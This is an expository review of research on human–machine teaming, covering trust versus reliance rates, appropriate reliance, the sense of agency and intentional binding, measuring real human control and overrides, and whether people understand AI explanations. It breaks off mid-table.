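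Trust and reliance can also change at different times. When Ebinger and colleagues made the simulated car swerve into the next lane, drivers' trust fell at once and took time to recover. Their attention to the driving rose when the swerving began and dropped as soon as it stopped.

Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, tracked people's eyes as they played Overcooked with clumsy, rigid and adaptive agents. The researchers used measures such as how often people looked back at something and how far their gaze travelled to predict both their trust and how much they contributed to the team. This could avoid interrupting the game to ask questions. But if the same eye movements predict both trust and contribution, a researcher needs another measure to tell which has changed.

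### The same reliance rate, 32 points apart

Employers can often record reliance directly, so they may not mind that trust predicts it poorly. But a reliance rate is a weak proxy for good cooperation.

Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 choices, each with two options, and is right 80 times. One person follows it in exactly those 80 cases, picks the other option in the remaining 20, and scores 100. A second person also follows the aid 80 times, but at random. On average, this person follows 80% of the right advice, which gives 64 correct answers, and rejects 20% of the wrong advice, which gives four more, for a score of 68. A third follows the aid every time and scores 80.

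| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the right advice | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Follows a random 80% (average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Always follows | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The first two people both have a reliance rate of 80%, but their scores differ by 32 points. Someone who follows all 20 pieces of wrong advice and 60 of the 80 pieces of right advice has the same reliance rate and scores even lower, at 60.

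The second person follows the aid in 80% of cases, which matches its 80% accuracy. Patton calls this probability matching and reports that people sometimes do it, although more often they use a machine less than its accuracy warrants. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would do better to follow the aid every time, unless they are right more than 80% of the time on their own.

This is also a problem for trust calibration, the popular goal of matching people's trust to the machine's accuracy. Patton notes that researchers tend to assume people with well-calibrated trust will also rely on the machine the right amount. That doesn't follow if trust only weakly predicts reliance, and a perfectly calibrated trust rating is then compatible with any row of the table.

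She does think trust is worth measuring for its own sake. An operator who has to use a machine they distrust may feel more stress and spend more time watching it, which leaves less attention for everything else.

A reliance rate can also include cases where the aid had no influence. For example, a person might answer two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time without ever looking at an aid that is correct 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the aid's, they will still give the same answer as the aid in 62% of cases (56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong). They would appear to follow its advice most of the time in a log that records only final answers.

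Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice solves this, because the researcher can see whether they changed their minds. But committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the advice. Holland and colleagues wonder whether it affected how participants in their experiment saw the machine's recommendations.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. In Love, Gronau and colleagues' *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), 89 people estimated the proportion of two colours in an image, saw a machine's estimate and then revised their own. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

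weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person says 40%, the machine says 60% and the person changes to 46%, the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. That is close to the average in many studies of advice. But an average of 0.3 can also come from someone who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it completely the other three. Love and colleagues checked each person's answers separately and found that averaging the two estimates was the most common strategy. They describe the weight of advice as a measure of trust, which is the substitution Patton warns against. Like a reliance rate, it also treats moving towards bad advice the same as moving towards good advice.

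### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need at least the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject.

In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, students followed 72% of the aid's correct recommendations to turn and 68% of its wrong ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the second, they followed 75% of the correct ones and 57% of the wrong ones. The students were much better at spotting bad advice in the second experiment, where the aid also gave more of it. A researcher who looked only at the overall reliance rate would miss this difference, because the rate was about 71% in both experiments.

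The students were better at spotting bad advice, but they still did not use the aid well. Assuming they went the other way whenever they rejected a turn, they chose the better direction about 67% of the time in both experiments. Always following the aid would have raised this to 87.5% in the first experiment and 75% in the second.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also separates the two numbers, using a hit rate for accepting correct advice and a correct-rejection rate for rejecting wrong advice. The two rates had a moderate positive correlation. If people had differed only in how willing they were to follow the machine, the correlation would have been negative, because someone who accepts everything gets every hit and no correct rejections. The positive correlation suggests that some people were better than others at telling good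 advice from bad, although differences between the experimental conditions may have contributed. Trust ratings correlated strongly with how usable people found the system.

The clearest test records people's answers before and after they see the machine's advice. It measures how often they switch when they were wrong and the machine was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the machine was wrong. Holland and colleagues collected the data for this test but counted every switch as reliance, whether or not the machine was right.

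Judging each case by whether the advice turned out to be right can be unfair to the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone and can't tell when an 80% accurate aid is wrong should always follow it. They will then follow all of its wrong advice, which looks like blind faith even though it is the best they can do. A low rejection rate for wrong advice is therefore a reason to check whether people could have told that the advice was wrong. If they couldn't, the display may be at fault rather than their judgement.

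Researchers also have to decide what counts as right advice. Pharmer and colleagues' aid scored each turn on safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation, and advice counted as wrong if turning the other way had a better total score. When the advice was wrong in the second experiment, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The students who followed the wrong advice therefore did better on safety, and a captain who cared mainly about avoiding collisions would have called that advice right. The paper doesn't explain this result. The other two criteria may have outweighed safety on those trials, or the figures may be wrong.

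## Does feeling in control mean being in control?

The students who steered the simulated ship could reject any of the aid's advice, so they made the final decision on every turn. Many people would call this being in control, which can mean three things: the feeling of causing an outcome, which psychologists call the sense of agency; the power to change the outcome; and the use of that power when it matters. A person can feel they caused an outcome they had no power to change, or have that power and never use it.

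### A test for actual control

A person has control over an outcome if acting differently would have changed it in the way they intended. Suppose Maria supervises a robot arm that lifts crates of glass, with a stop button she can press. If the arm starts to tip a crate and she stops it, she controlled the outcome as long as the crate would otherwise have fallen. On a day when she never touches the button, she is still in control if pressing it would have stopped the arm.

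Some buttons don't let people control the arm "in the way they intended." If the button cuts power to the gripper and drops the crate, Maria can change what happens but can't save the glass. The button can also act too late. If the arm takes two seconds to stop but only one to tip a crate, the button will work in a demonstration but won't stop the arm before the crate tips.

| What happens | Does Maria feel in control? | Can she save the crate? | Does she? |
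|---|---|---|---|
| The button works, and she presses it in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The button works, but she is reading her messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| The button is dead, but the arm's own sensor stops it just as she presses | Yes | No | No |
| The button works, but she believes it is dead and doesn't try | No | Yes | No |

The test can mislead when there is a backup. If a colleague with a second button would have pressed it in time, the crate was safe whatever Maria did, so by this test she had no control. Nor did the colleague, if Maria would have pressed hers in time. The sensible fix is to test the two of them together, or each with the other absent. Similarly, the third row doesn't show that Maria's button is unimportant, because she will need a working one when the sensor fails.

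Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but an engineer can estimate it by having the arm tip empty crates and pressing the button in a random half of the trials.

Maria may not use the power she has. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for someone who oversees a machine. A working button meets only the first, which is that they have an action that would avert the risk. They must also know that the risk is coming and which action would help, be able to carry it out, and want to do so.

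*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also considers the downsides of stepping in, such as effort, delay and damage to someone's reputation. If pressing the stop button always halts the line for twenty minutes and annoys the manager, Maria may hardly dare to press it, even though it works.

### Two measures of the feeling

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they feel that they caused something. One weakness of these explicit ratings is that people normally pay little attention to the experience. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes it as "phenomenologically thin", unlike the vivid experience of seeing. People may also guess what the researcher hopes to find.

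Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people act deliberately, they tend to judge the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were.

In *Discrepancy between explicit judgement of agency and implicit feeling of agency* (2015), Saito, Takahata and colleagues measured this with a clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. Their 25 participants, whose average age was about 65, pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been either when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. In other blocks, they only pressed the key or only heard the tone, which gave a baseline for each judgement.

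People judged the key press to be 71 milliseconds later when it produced a tone, and the tone to be 114 milliseconds earlier when they had produced it. The binding score is the sum of the two shifts:

binding = 71 + 114 = 185 milliseconds

If binding and ratings measure the same feeling, people with high scores on one should tend to have high scores on the other.

### Little or no correlation

Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later, and held down the space bar for as long as the gap had seemed to last. They also used the space bar to reproduce the gaps between two tones that a computer played. The binding score was how much shorter the gap seemed when they had pressed the key. After each block of key presses, they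 rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones.

The correlations between binding and this rating were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 for the three delays, and none was statistically significant. Binding scores at different delays correlated with one another at 0.41 to 0.72, so they measured something consistent about each person. A questionnaire about how much control people feel they have over their lives predicted the rating no better, with a correlation of 0.02.

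Dewey and Knoblich chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The highest correlation they found was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.38. Binding and the rating could still be modestly related, but not strongly enough for binding to replace the rating.

Saito and colleagues used a different explicit measure. People moved a joystick they couldn't see while watching a virtual hand on a screen. Sometimes the virtual hand moved at a slightly different angle or after a delay, and people said whether its movement matched their own. The correlations between binding and scores from this task ranged from −0.32 to 0.22. None was significant, but with only 25 people a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be significant, so this study is much weaker evidence than Dewey and Knoblich's.

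Neither explicit question was ideal. Dewey and Knoblich admit that there was little doubt about who had caused the tones. Saito and colleagues' question tests both how people experience their own actions and how well they notice a mismatch.

*Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* reports that some changes to an experiment affected ratings and binding in the same way, yet the two never correlated significantly. Both findings can be true, just as improving a machine can increase both trust and reliance even if the most trusting people don't rely on it the most. Binding might respond to some of the same causes as the feeling of control without being useful for comparing people.

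An experiment on shared movement is more worrying for researchers who study teamwork. Dewey and Knoblich describe a study by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement that carried a second person along. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency. If the same happened in a self-steering car, a driver who was only resting their hands on the wheel could get a high binding score.

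### Does binding measure agency at all?

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Intentional Binding* that the standard experiments compare two conditions that differ in more than agency. In one, people press a key, and in the other they sit still and watch or listen. Moving can itself change how people perceive time.

The first experiment reproduced the usual result. Forty people underestimated the gap before a shape changed colour by 149 milliseconds when they had pressed a key to change it, and by 79 milliseconds when they had only watched. In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one condition, the key turned a white shape yellow. In the other, the shape was already changing colour at random, and its last change came shortly after the key press.

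People felt responsible for the colour change in the first condition but not in the second, but they underestimated the time gap by about the same amount in both, 131 and 143 milliseconds. The data were about seven times as likely if agency made no difference as if it had an effect of the size earlier studies reported. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people simply perceive events as closer together in time when they seem to belong together.

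A defender of binding could point out that the key press triggered the last colour change in both conditions. Pressing later would have delayed that change, so people had a little actual control that they didn't feel. Binding may have reflected that connection when the ratings did not. This would make binding more interesting, but it still wouldn't measure the feeling of control.

*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) defends the traditional view against a different challenge. In a virtual-reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, people showed as much binding when they watched a fake hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves, although they reported less agency when watching. The researchers concluded that binding comes from seeing one event cause another, whether or not the person intended it.

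Wiesing and Zimmermann ran three similar experiments with 26 people each. The gap between the button press and a tone was 467 milliseconds on average, and people judged it shorter when they had pressed the button themselves.

| Experiment | Judged gap after pressing the button | Judged gap after watching a fake hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps of the same length presented together | 271 ms | 335 ms |
| Gaps in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms |
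| Random order, with a recording of the person's own movements | 378 ms | 410 ms |

They had suspected that Suzuki and colleagues missed the difference because people's estimates tend to drift towards the average when they judge gaps of mixed lengths. But grouping gaps of the same length did not detectably reduce the drift, and the difference appeared in either order. The disagreement between the two studies remains unexplained, though differences in equipment may have contributed.

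These experiments also don't answer Gutzeit and colleagues, because people moved their hand in one condition and kept it still in the other. *The sense of agency in near and far space* describes an experiment with a better comparison, in which the experimenter sometimes pressed the participant's finger onto the button. There was no evidence that voluntary presses produced more binding than presses made by the experimenter. Both kinds of press produced more binding than watching a light come on by itself.

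Researchers still disagree about what causes binding, but they clearly shouldn't use it alone to judge whether a machine leaves people feeling in control.

### More feeling, less power

Ratings are a better measure of the feeling of control, but that feeling can increase as people's actual control decreases. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. In one condition, the computer ignored key presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way. People did better with this help and reported a stronger sense of agency, even though the computer had discarded many of their commands.

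When the computer discarded a command, the person's choice made no difference, so they had less control over the dot's path. They may not have minded, because they wanted the dot in the square and it got there. They would have noticed the loss if they had wanted to steer somewhere else. A driver with a lane-keeping system could likewise feel fully in control until they need to swerve around something the system hasn't detected.

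People also seem to value having a say even when it is very limited. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied why people avoid algorithms that forecast better than they do, especially after seeing the algorithms make mistakes. In three studies, people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

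This held even when Dietvorst and colleagues severely restricted the adjustments, and the size of the permitted adjustment made relatively little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a student will score 60 on a test, and a person who knows the student expects 80. If the person can move the forecast by at most 2 points, the final forecast is 62. They have some control, since they moved the forecast in the direction they intended, but very little over how good it is. If the limit were 20 points, they would have ten times as much control, but Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that they would be only slightly more willing to use the algorithm.

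Satisfaction is therefore a poor proxy for control. It may show whether people have some control, but not how much. A company could replace a powerful override with a nearly useless one and see little change in its satisfaction scores.

The tight limit is not necessarily a trick, though. If the algorithm is usually right, the limit keeps people's adjustments from doing much damage, and they get better forecasts than if they had rejected the algorithm. In forecasting, a designer can reasonably satisfy people's wish for a say by allowing a small adjustment, but someone who supervises a robot arm needs a button that actually stops it.

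### What an override count can show

Organisations that want evidence that people use their control over a machine often count overrides, cases where a person rejects or changes the machine's recommendation. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* advises managers to count the overrides in three important workflows over six months and look at what happened next. A count of zero may mean that the machine was good or the override useless. It may also mean that the supervisors have real authority but have stopped looking, or that they look carefully but can't tell when the machine is wrong.

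An override rate is 100% minus the reliance rate, so it has the same weakness. In the next table, four invented supervisors each check 500 recommendations. Because each answer is yes or no, rejecting a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision.

| Supervisor and machine | Machine's errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a good machine | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
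| Inattentive, with a poor machine | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Vigilant, with a poor machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Meddling, with a good machine | 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The first two supervisors both have an override rate of 2%, and the last two have a rate of 20%. In each pair, one supervisor ends up with no wrong decisions and the other with 90. The override rate is informative only when read with the second column, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

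Needless overrides are a problem. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data-protection authority CNIL, describes a study in which clinicians who were more familiar with a machine-learning system followed its advice less often, whether or not the advice was accurate. An administrator who saw only these clinicians' higher override rate might have mistaken it for expert vigilance.

Researchers can learn much more when they know which recommendations were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at a child-maltreatment hotline who used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Some of the scores they saw were miscalculated. The researchers could identify these cases, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This is good evidence that the workers used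 their power selectively.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes a study in which human monitors were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small. When they did adjust one with a large error, they also tended to change it by less. Counting adjustments would have shown that the monitors intervened, but not that they did so least often where they could have helped most.

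The two studies don't necessarily conflict. According to the Oxford post, the value of human oversight probably depends on the monitors' expertise and on whether they can see and process the information behind a recommendation. The hotline workers were doing their normal job and presumably knew things about each call that the score didn't reflect.

### Planting errors

An organisation can mix some deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and record which errors the supervisor catches, rather than wait for an accidental miscalculation. Airports do something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

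Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 recommendations, including 50 planted errors, and rejects 40 of the planted errors. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The supervisor also rejects 24 of the 950 real recommendations. On careful review, 16 of these turn out to be wrong and 8 right.

If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the 16 that the supervisor caught are about 80% of the total:

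estimated real errors = 16 / 0.80 = 20

About four real errors therefore got through. The supervisor also rejected 8 of roughly 930 correct recommendations, less than 1%. None of this can be worked out from the override rate alone, which was 64 out of 1,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the supervisor catches planted and real errors at the same rate. Planted errors are often cruder than real ones, because someone has to invent them. If the supervisor catches 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, there were about 40 real errors and 24 got through. An organisation can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes the machine has made before, though these won't resemble a new kind of failure.

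Planting too many errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In this example, the supervisor faces 70 errors instead of 20 and may become more alert, or start to distrust a machine that is quite good. The organisation must also make sure that a planted error the supervisor misses never reaches a patient or a customer.

Even a perfect detection rate shows only that the supervisor notices errors and tries to correct them. The organisation should also check the outcomes of some overrides. If the software records the supervisor's objection but carries out the original recommendation anyway, the log will contain an override even though the supervisor had no control over what happened.

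## How can a test of understanding be passed without understanding the machine?

A supervisor may catch most of the planted errors because they know the work very well, even if they know nothing about the machine. Someone who understands a machine can predict what it will do, say what would change its output, and notice when it is wrong. Researchers test each of these abilities. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites studies of whether people can predict a model's behaviour, detect its errors or make better decisions with its help. Most of these studies are about explanations, which developers add to help people understand AI systems better.

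### Three abilities that come apart

Suppose a program labels photographs of animals "wolf" or "husky" and is wrong about half the time. It chooses "wolf" whenever the background has enough snow, regardless of the animal. Most of the photographs contain some snow, and by coincidence the animals in the snowiest ones have dark fur.

| Person | Predicts the label? | Knows what would change it? | Notices errors? |
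|---|---|---|---|
| Omar thinks the program goes by fur, and can't tell wolves from huskies | Yes | No | No |
| Priya knows that snow pushes it towards "wolf" but not how much it takes, and can't tell the animals apart | Often not | Yes | No |
| Ruth is a zoologist who has no idea how the program works | No | No | Yes |

Each of them would pass a test of one ability. Omar could get every prediction right until someone showed him a dark dog on a lawn.

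### Predicting an AI or working with it

Asking people to predict an AI's output is a popular test because it is easy to run and has a right answer. But people rarely use an AI for the purpose of predicting its output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) call prediction a proxy task, meaning an artificial task that stands in for the work people would really do with the machine. They used the same material in a proxy task and a real one to see whether the results would match.

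People saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, which were right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, the AI's explanation showed four other plates that it had classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call these explanations inductive, because people have to work out the pattern from examples. For the other half, the explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which they call a deductive explanation.

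In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the AI's explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
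| Explanation most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy overall | 64% with both | No detectable difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

People who were predicting the AI's output trusted and preferred the examples, while people who were making decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers were much better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw examples. When the advice was right, they were about as accurate with examples (78%) as with ingredient lists (81%). A developer who chose the explanation that decision-makers trusted more would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people who saw them accepted wrong advice about half the time.

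Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither proxy tasks nor ratings reliably predict how people will perform in real decisions. Their case against ratings is stronger than their case against proxy tasks. Accuracy did not differ between the explanations in the proxy task, nor in the real task when all decisions are taken together. The proxy task did not, however, reveal the gap in accuracy when the advice was wrong. The trust ratings from the proxy task did favour the explanation that later protected people better against wrong advice. This may be luck, since with only two explanations to compare, even an uninformative measure would have an even chance of favouring the better one.

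The trust and accuracy figures are averages, so they don't show whether the individuals who trusted the AI most made the worst decisions.

The prediction scores were poor. People who had the explanations to study correctly predicted an average of 64% of the AI's answers. The true fat content was on the screen, so someone could have predicted 75% without understanding the AI at all, by ignoring every explanation and assuming that the AI would be right.

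In the real decisions, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. Explanations helped, but accepting every recommendation, a similar benchmark, would have made people right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because they demand different amounts of attention. People have to think about an AI's explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can make a decision after only glancing at its recommendation. In the first experiment, people found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the decision-makers avoided this effort by accepting the AI's advice.

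A third study, in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, gave some support for this. Talking through an explanation makes it hard to ignore, and eight of the 11 preferred the examples, like the people in the prediction task and unlike the other decision-makers. But 11 people, mostly graduate students, are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers didn't measure how much attention anyone paid in the second experiment.

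### Does the result hold up?

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still be specific to plates of food and a scripted AI.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between ratings and performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes two such studies. In one, by Hase and Bansal, people rated whether an explanation showed them why a system had answered as it did, but the ratings did not predict how well people could anticipate what the system would do. In the other, how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

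The evidence for a difference between types of explanation is weaker. Schuff and colleagues report that a 2025 meta-analysis by Haag, which combined studies of AI-supported decisions, found no significant difference in performance between explanation types, so it is risky to conclude from the food experiments that examples are generally better than lists. The meta-analysis doesn't contradict the experiments, though. They also found no difference in overall accuracy, because the gap appeared only when the advice was wrong, which was a quarter of the time.

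### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge their understanding of much simpler machines. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. People then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

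People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after they had tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People who don't know a country's capital find out as soon as they try to name it, but they can use a zipper for decades without having to explain what holds the teeth together.

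People may pass such a test because they mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A questionnaire item such as "I understand how the AI works" has the same ambiguity, so a person who uses the AI every day could honestly agree with it. Another possible cause, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or get from an AI.

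In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who use AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of loan applications, each with an AI's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Colours showed how much each detail about the applicant had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

The colours came from SHAP, a widely used explanation method. It starts from the average risk, which was 32% in this data, and divides the difference between that and an applicant's predicted risk among the applicant's details. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. If a bad credit record had added 40 points and everything else 3, the prediction would have been:

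32 − 7 + 40 + 3 = 68%

The sum is exact for that applicant, but the lender can't use it to work out how having three dependants would change the next applicant's risk, because the effect of one detail can depend on the others. Someone who reads a few of these sums may believe they have learned the program's general rules.

Forty people took part with a moderator present, and another 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

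| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or just under 1.9 correct answers. People averaged 2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 online, only a little better than guessing.

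The online group felt that the explanations had improved their understanding. Taking the test didn't change their confidence, so they evidently hadn't noticed how badly they were doing. After they saw their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

Chromik and colleagues see the illusion of explanatory depth in both groups. The moderated group fits the original pattern well, because people's ratings of their own understanding fell when they tried to write an explanation. In the online group, writing an explanation had no detectable effect, and ratings fell only when people learned their scores. That fall may reflect ordinary overconfidence, corrected by disappointing scores. The online group also spent much less time on each step, and people who barely try to explain something can't discover the gaps in their explanation, which is what breaks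 the illusion.

Some of the mismatch may also come from the scale. Chromik and colleagues told people that a rating of 4 meant understanding which details mattered more than others. A person could know that credit history matters most and still put an applicant in the wrong range. Everyone who took the test had also seen the explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped.

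How easy people find an explanation is no better a guide to their understanding than how confident they feel. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easiest to understand when they grasped what was stated but misjudged what was left unsaid. A developer who judged explanations only by how clear people found them would have favoured the ones that people over-interpreted.

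### Feeling able to predict

Asking people whether they can tell what an AI will do next might get a better answer than asking whether they understand it, which could mean many things. A researcher can at least check whether someone's predictions are right. Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire on predictability, the Perceived System Predictability scale. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner".

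The scale separates two reasons a system might seem unpredictable. People may not have seen enough of it, or it may behave inconsistently. More observation can fix the first problem but not the second. The scale has two statements about each reason and two about whether people feel they can tell what the system will do. People hardly distinguished these three parts, which correlated at 0.88 to 0.90.

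Schuff and colleagues first tried the scale on 200 people who saw an imaginary program sort coloured shapes into two classes. They varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the program was, and the ratings differed between versions roughly as they should. The scale's internal consistency was 0.96.

They then compared perceived with actual predictability. Another 200 people saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative. The program added up scores for the individual words, so it handled negation badly and labelled "Wasn't good..." positive. Half of the labels were wrong. The participants predicted the program's labels for new sentences, then filled in the scale.

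People who felt able to predict the program were hardly any better at it than people who didn't. The correlation between the scale and the share of correct predictions was 0.05. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, so even at the top of the range the two would share less than 4% of their variance.

Schuff and colleagues nevertheless say that the scale predicts correctness, based on a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and accounts for other scores, including trust. In this model, people with higher trust made worse predictions, and people who felt better able to predict the program did somewhat better than others with similar trust. Since trust and perceived predictability rise together (their correlation was 0.56), the two tendencies may largely cancel out across the whole group. This pattern needs to be replicated with new people,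 and it doesn't help a developer who has only the scale scores and wants to know which users can predict the system.

Two further results show that people's feeling that they can predict the program and their actual ability to predict it depend on different things. People felt better able to predict the program when a heat map marked the important words than when a bar chart showed the same information, but the format had no detectable effect on their predictions. Random noise in the word scores made people's predictions worse without detectably lowering their ratings of how well they could predict. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so a small drop in the ratings could have gone unnoticed.

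People had noticed inconsistency in the program that sorted shapes, where they had no opinion of their own about whether a blue circle belongs in class A. Schuff and colleagues suggest that restaurant reviews misled them because everyone can read a review and decide whether it is positive. People may have mistaken their own judgment of a review for knowledge of what the program would say.

### A stricter prediction test

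*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) presents a prediction test that is harder to pass without understanding the program. The explanations tested were heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the program's answer.

People first study five images with the program's answers and the heat maps. They then predict its answers for seven new images without any heat maps, and repeat this twice more with new images. Hiding the explanation during the test matters because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a heat map formed the letter W whenever the program said "wolf", anyone who could see it would predict that answer perfectly without learning anything about how the program works.

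Each person saw only one kind of heat map. A comparison group saw the images and answers without any, and another group saw maps that had nothing to do with the program, in case people simply concentrate harder when they have something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues score an explanation by its utility:

utility = accuracy of people who trained with the explanation / accuracy of people who trained without it

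For example, in the last round of one experiment, people correctly predicted 84.1% of the program's answers after training with heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM, and 62.9% after training without heat maps. The utility is 84.1/62.9, or 1.34. A utility of 1 would mean that the heat maps made no difference.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 in each of three experiments. The first used a program that told wolves from huskies by the background of the image. The second used a program that distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third used a program that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

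| Utility over all three rounds | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Maps unrelated to the program | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Some heat maps clearly helped with the wolves and the leaves, though a different method worked best for each. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes, where the goal was to understand the program's mistakes. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the size of the improvement with the wolves.

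Colin and colleagues think the heat maps failed because they show which parts of an image the program relied on but not what it detected there. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the program responds to their shape, size or colour. Knowing the location is enough when one background is snow and the other is grass, but not when both animals have similar ears.

Developers often judge heat maps without involving people. They remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how far the program's confidence falls. This test is meant to show whether the map is faithful to the program. In these experiments, it did not predict which maps helped people, and the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

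For the wolves and the foxes, Colin and colleagues made sure that half of the answers people saw were wrong. To see why, suppose a program labels 90% of photographs correctly in ordinary use. Ruth, the zoologist, predicts that it will always be right, so 90% of her predictions are correct. A second person has learned that the program responds to snow and correctly predicts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its mistakes, which gives a lower score of 80%. If half of the program's answers were wrong, Ruth's score would fall to 50%, while the second person's would stay at 80%.

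| | Score on ordinary photographs | Score when half the answers are wrong |
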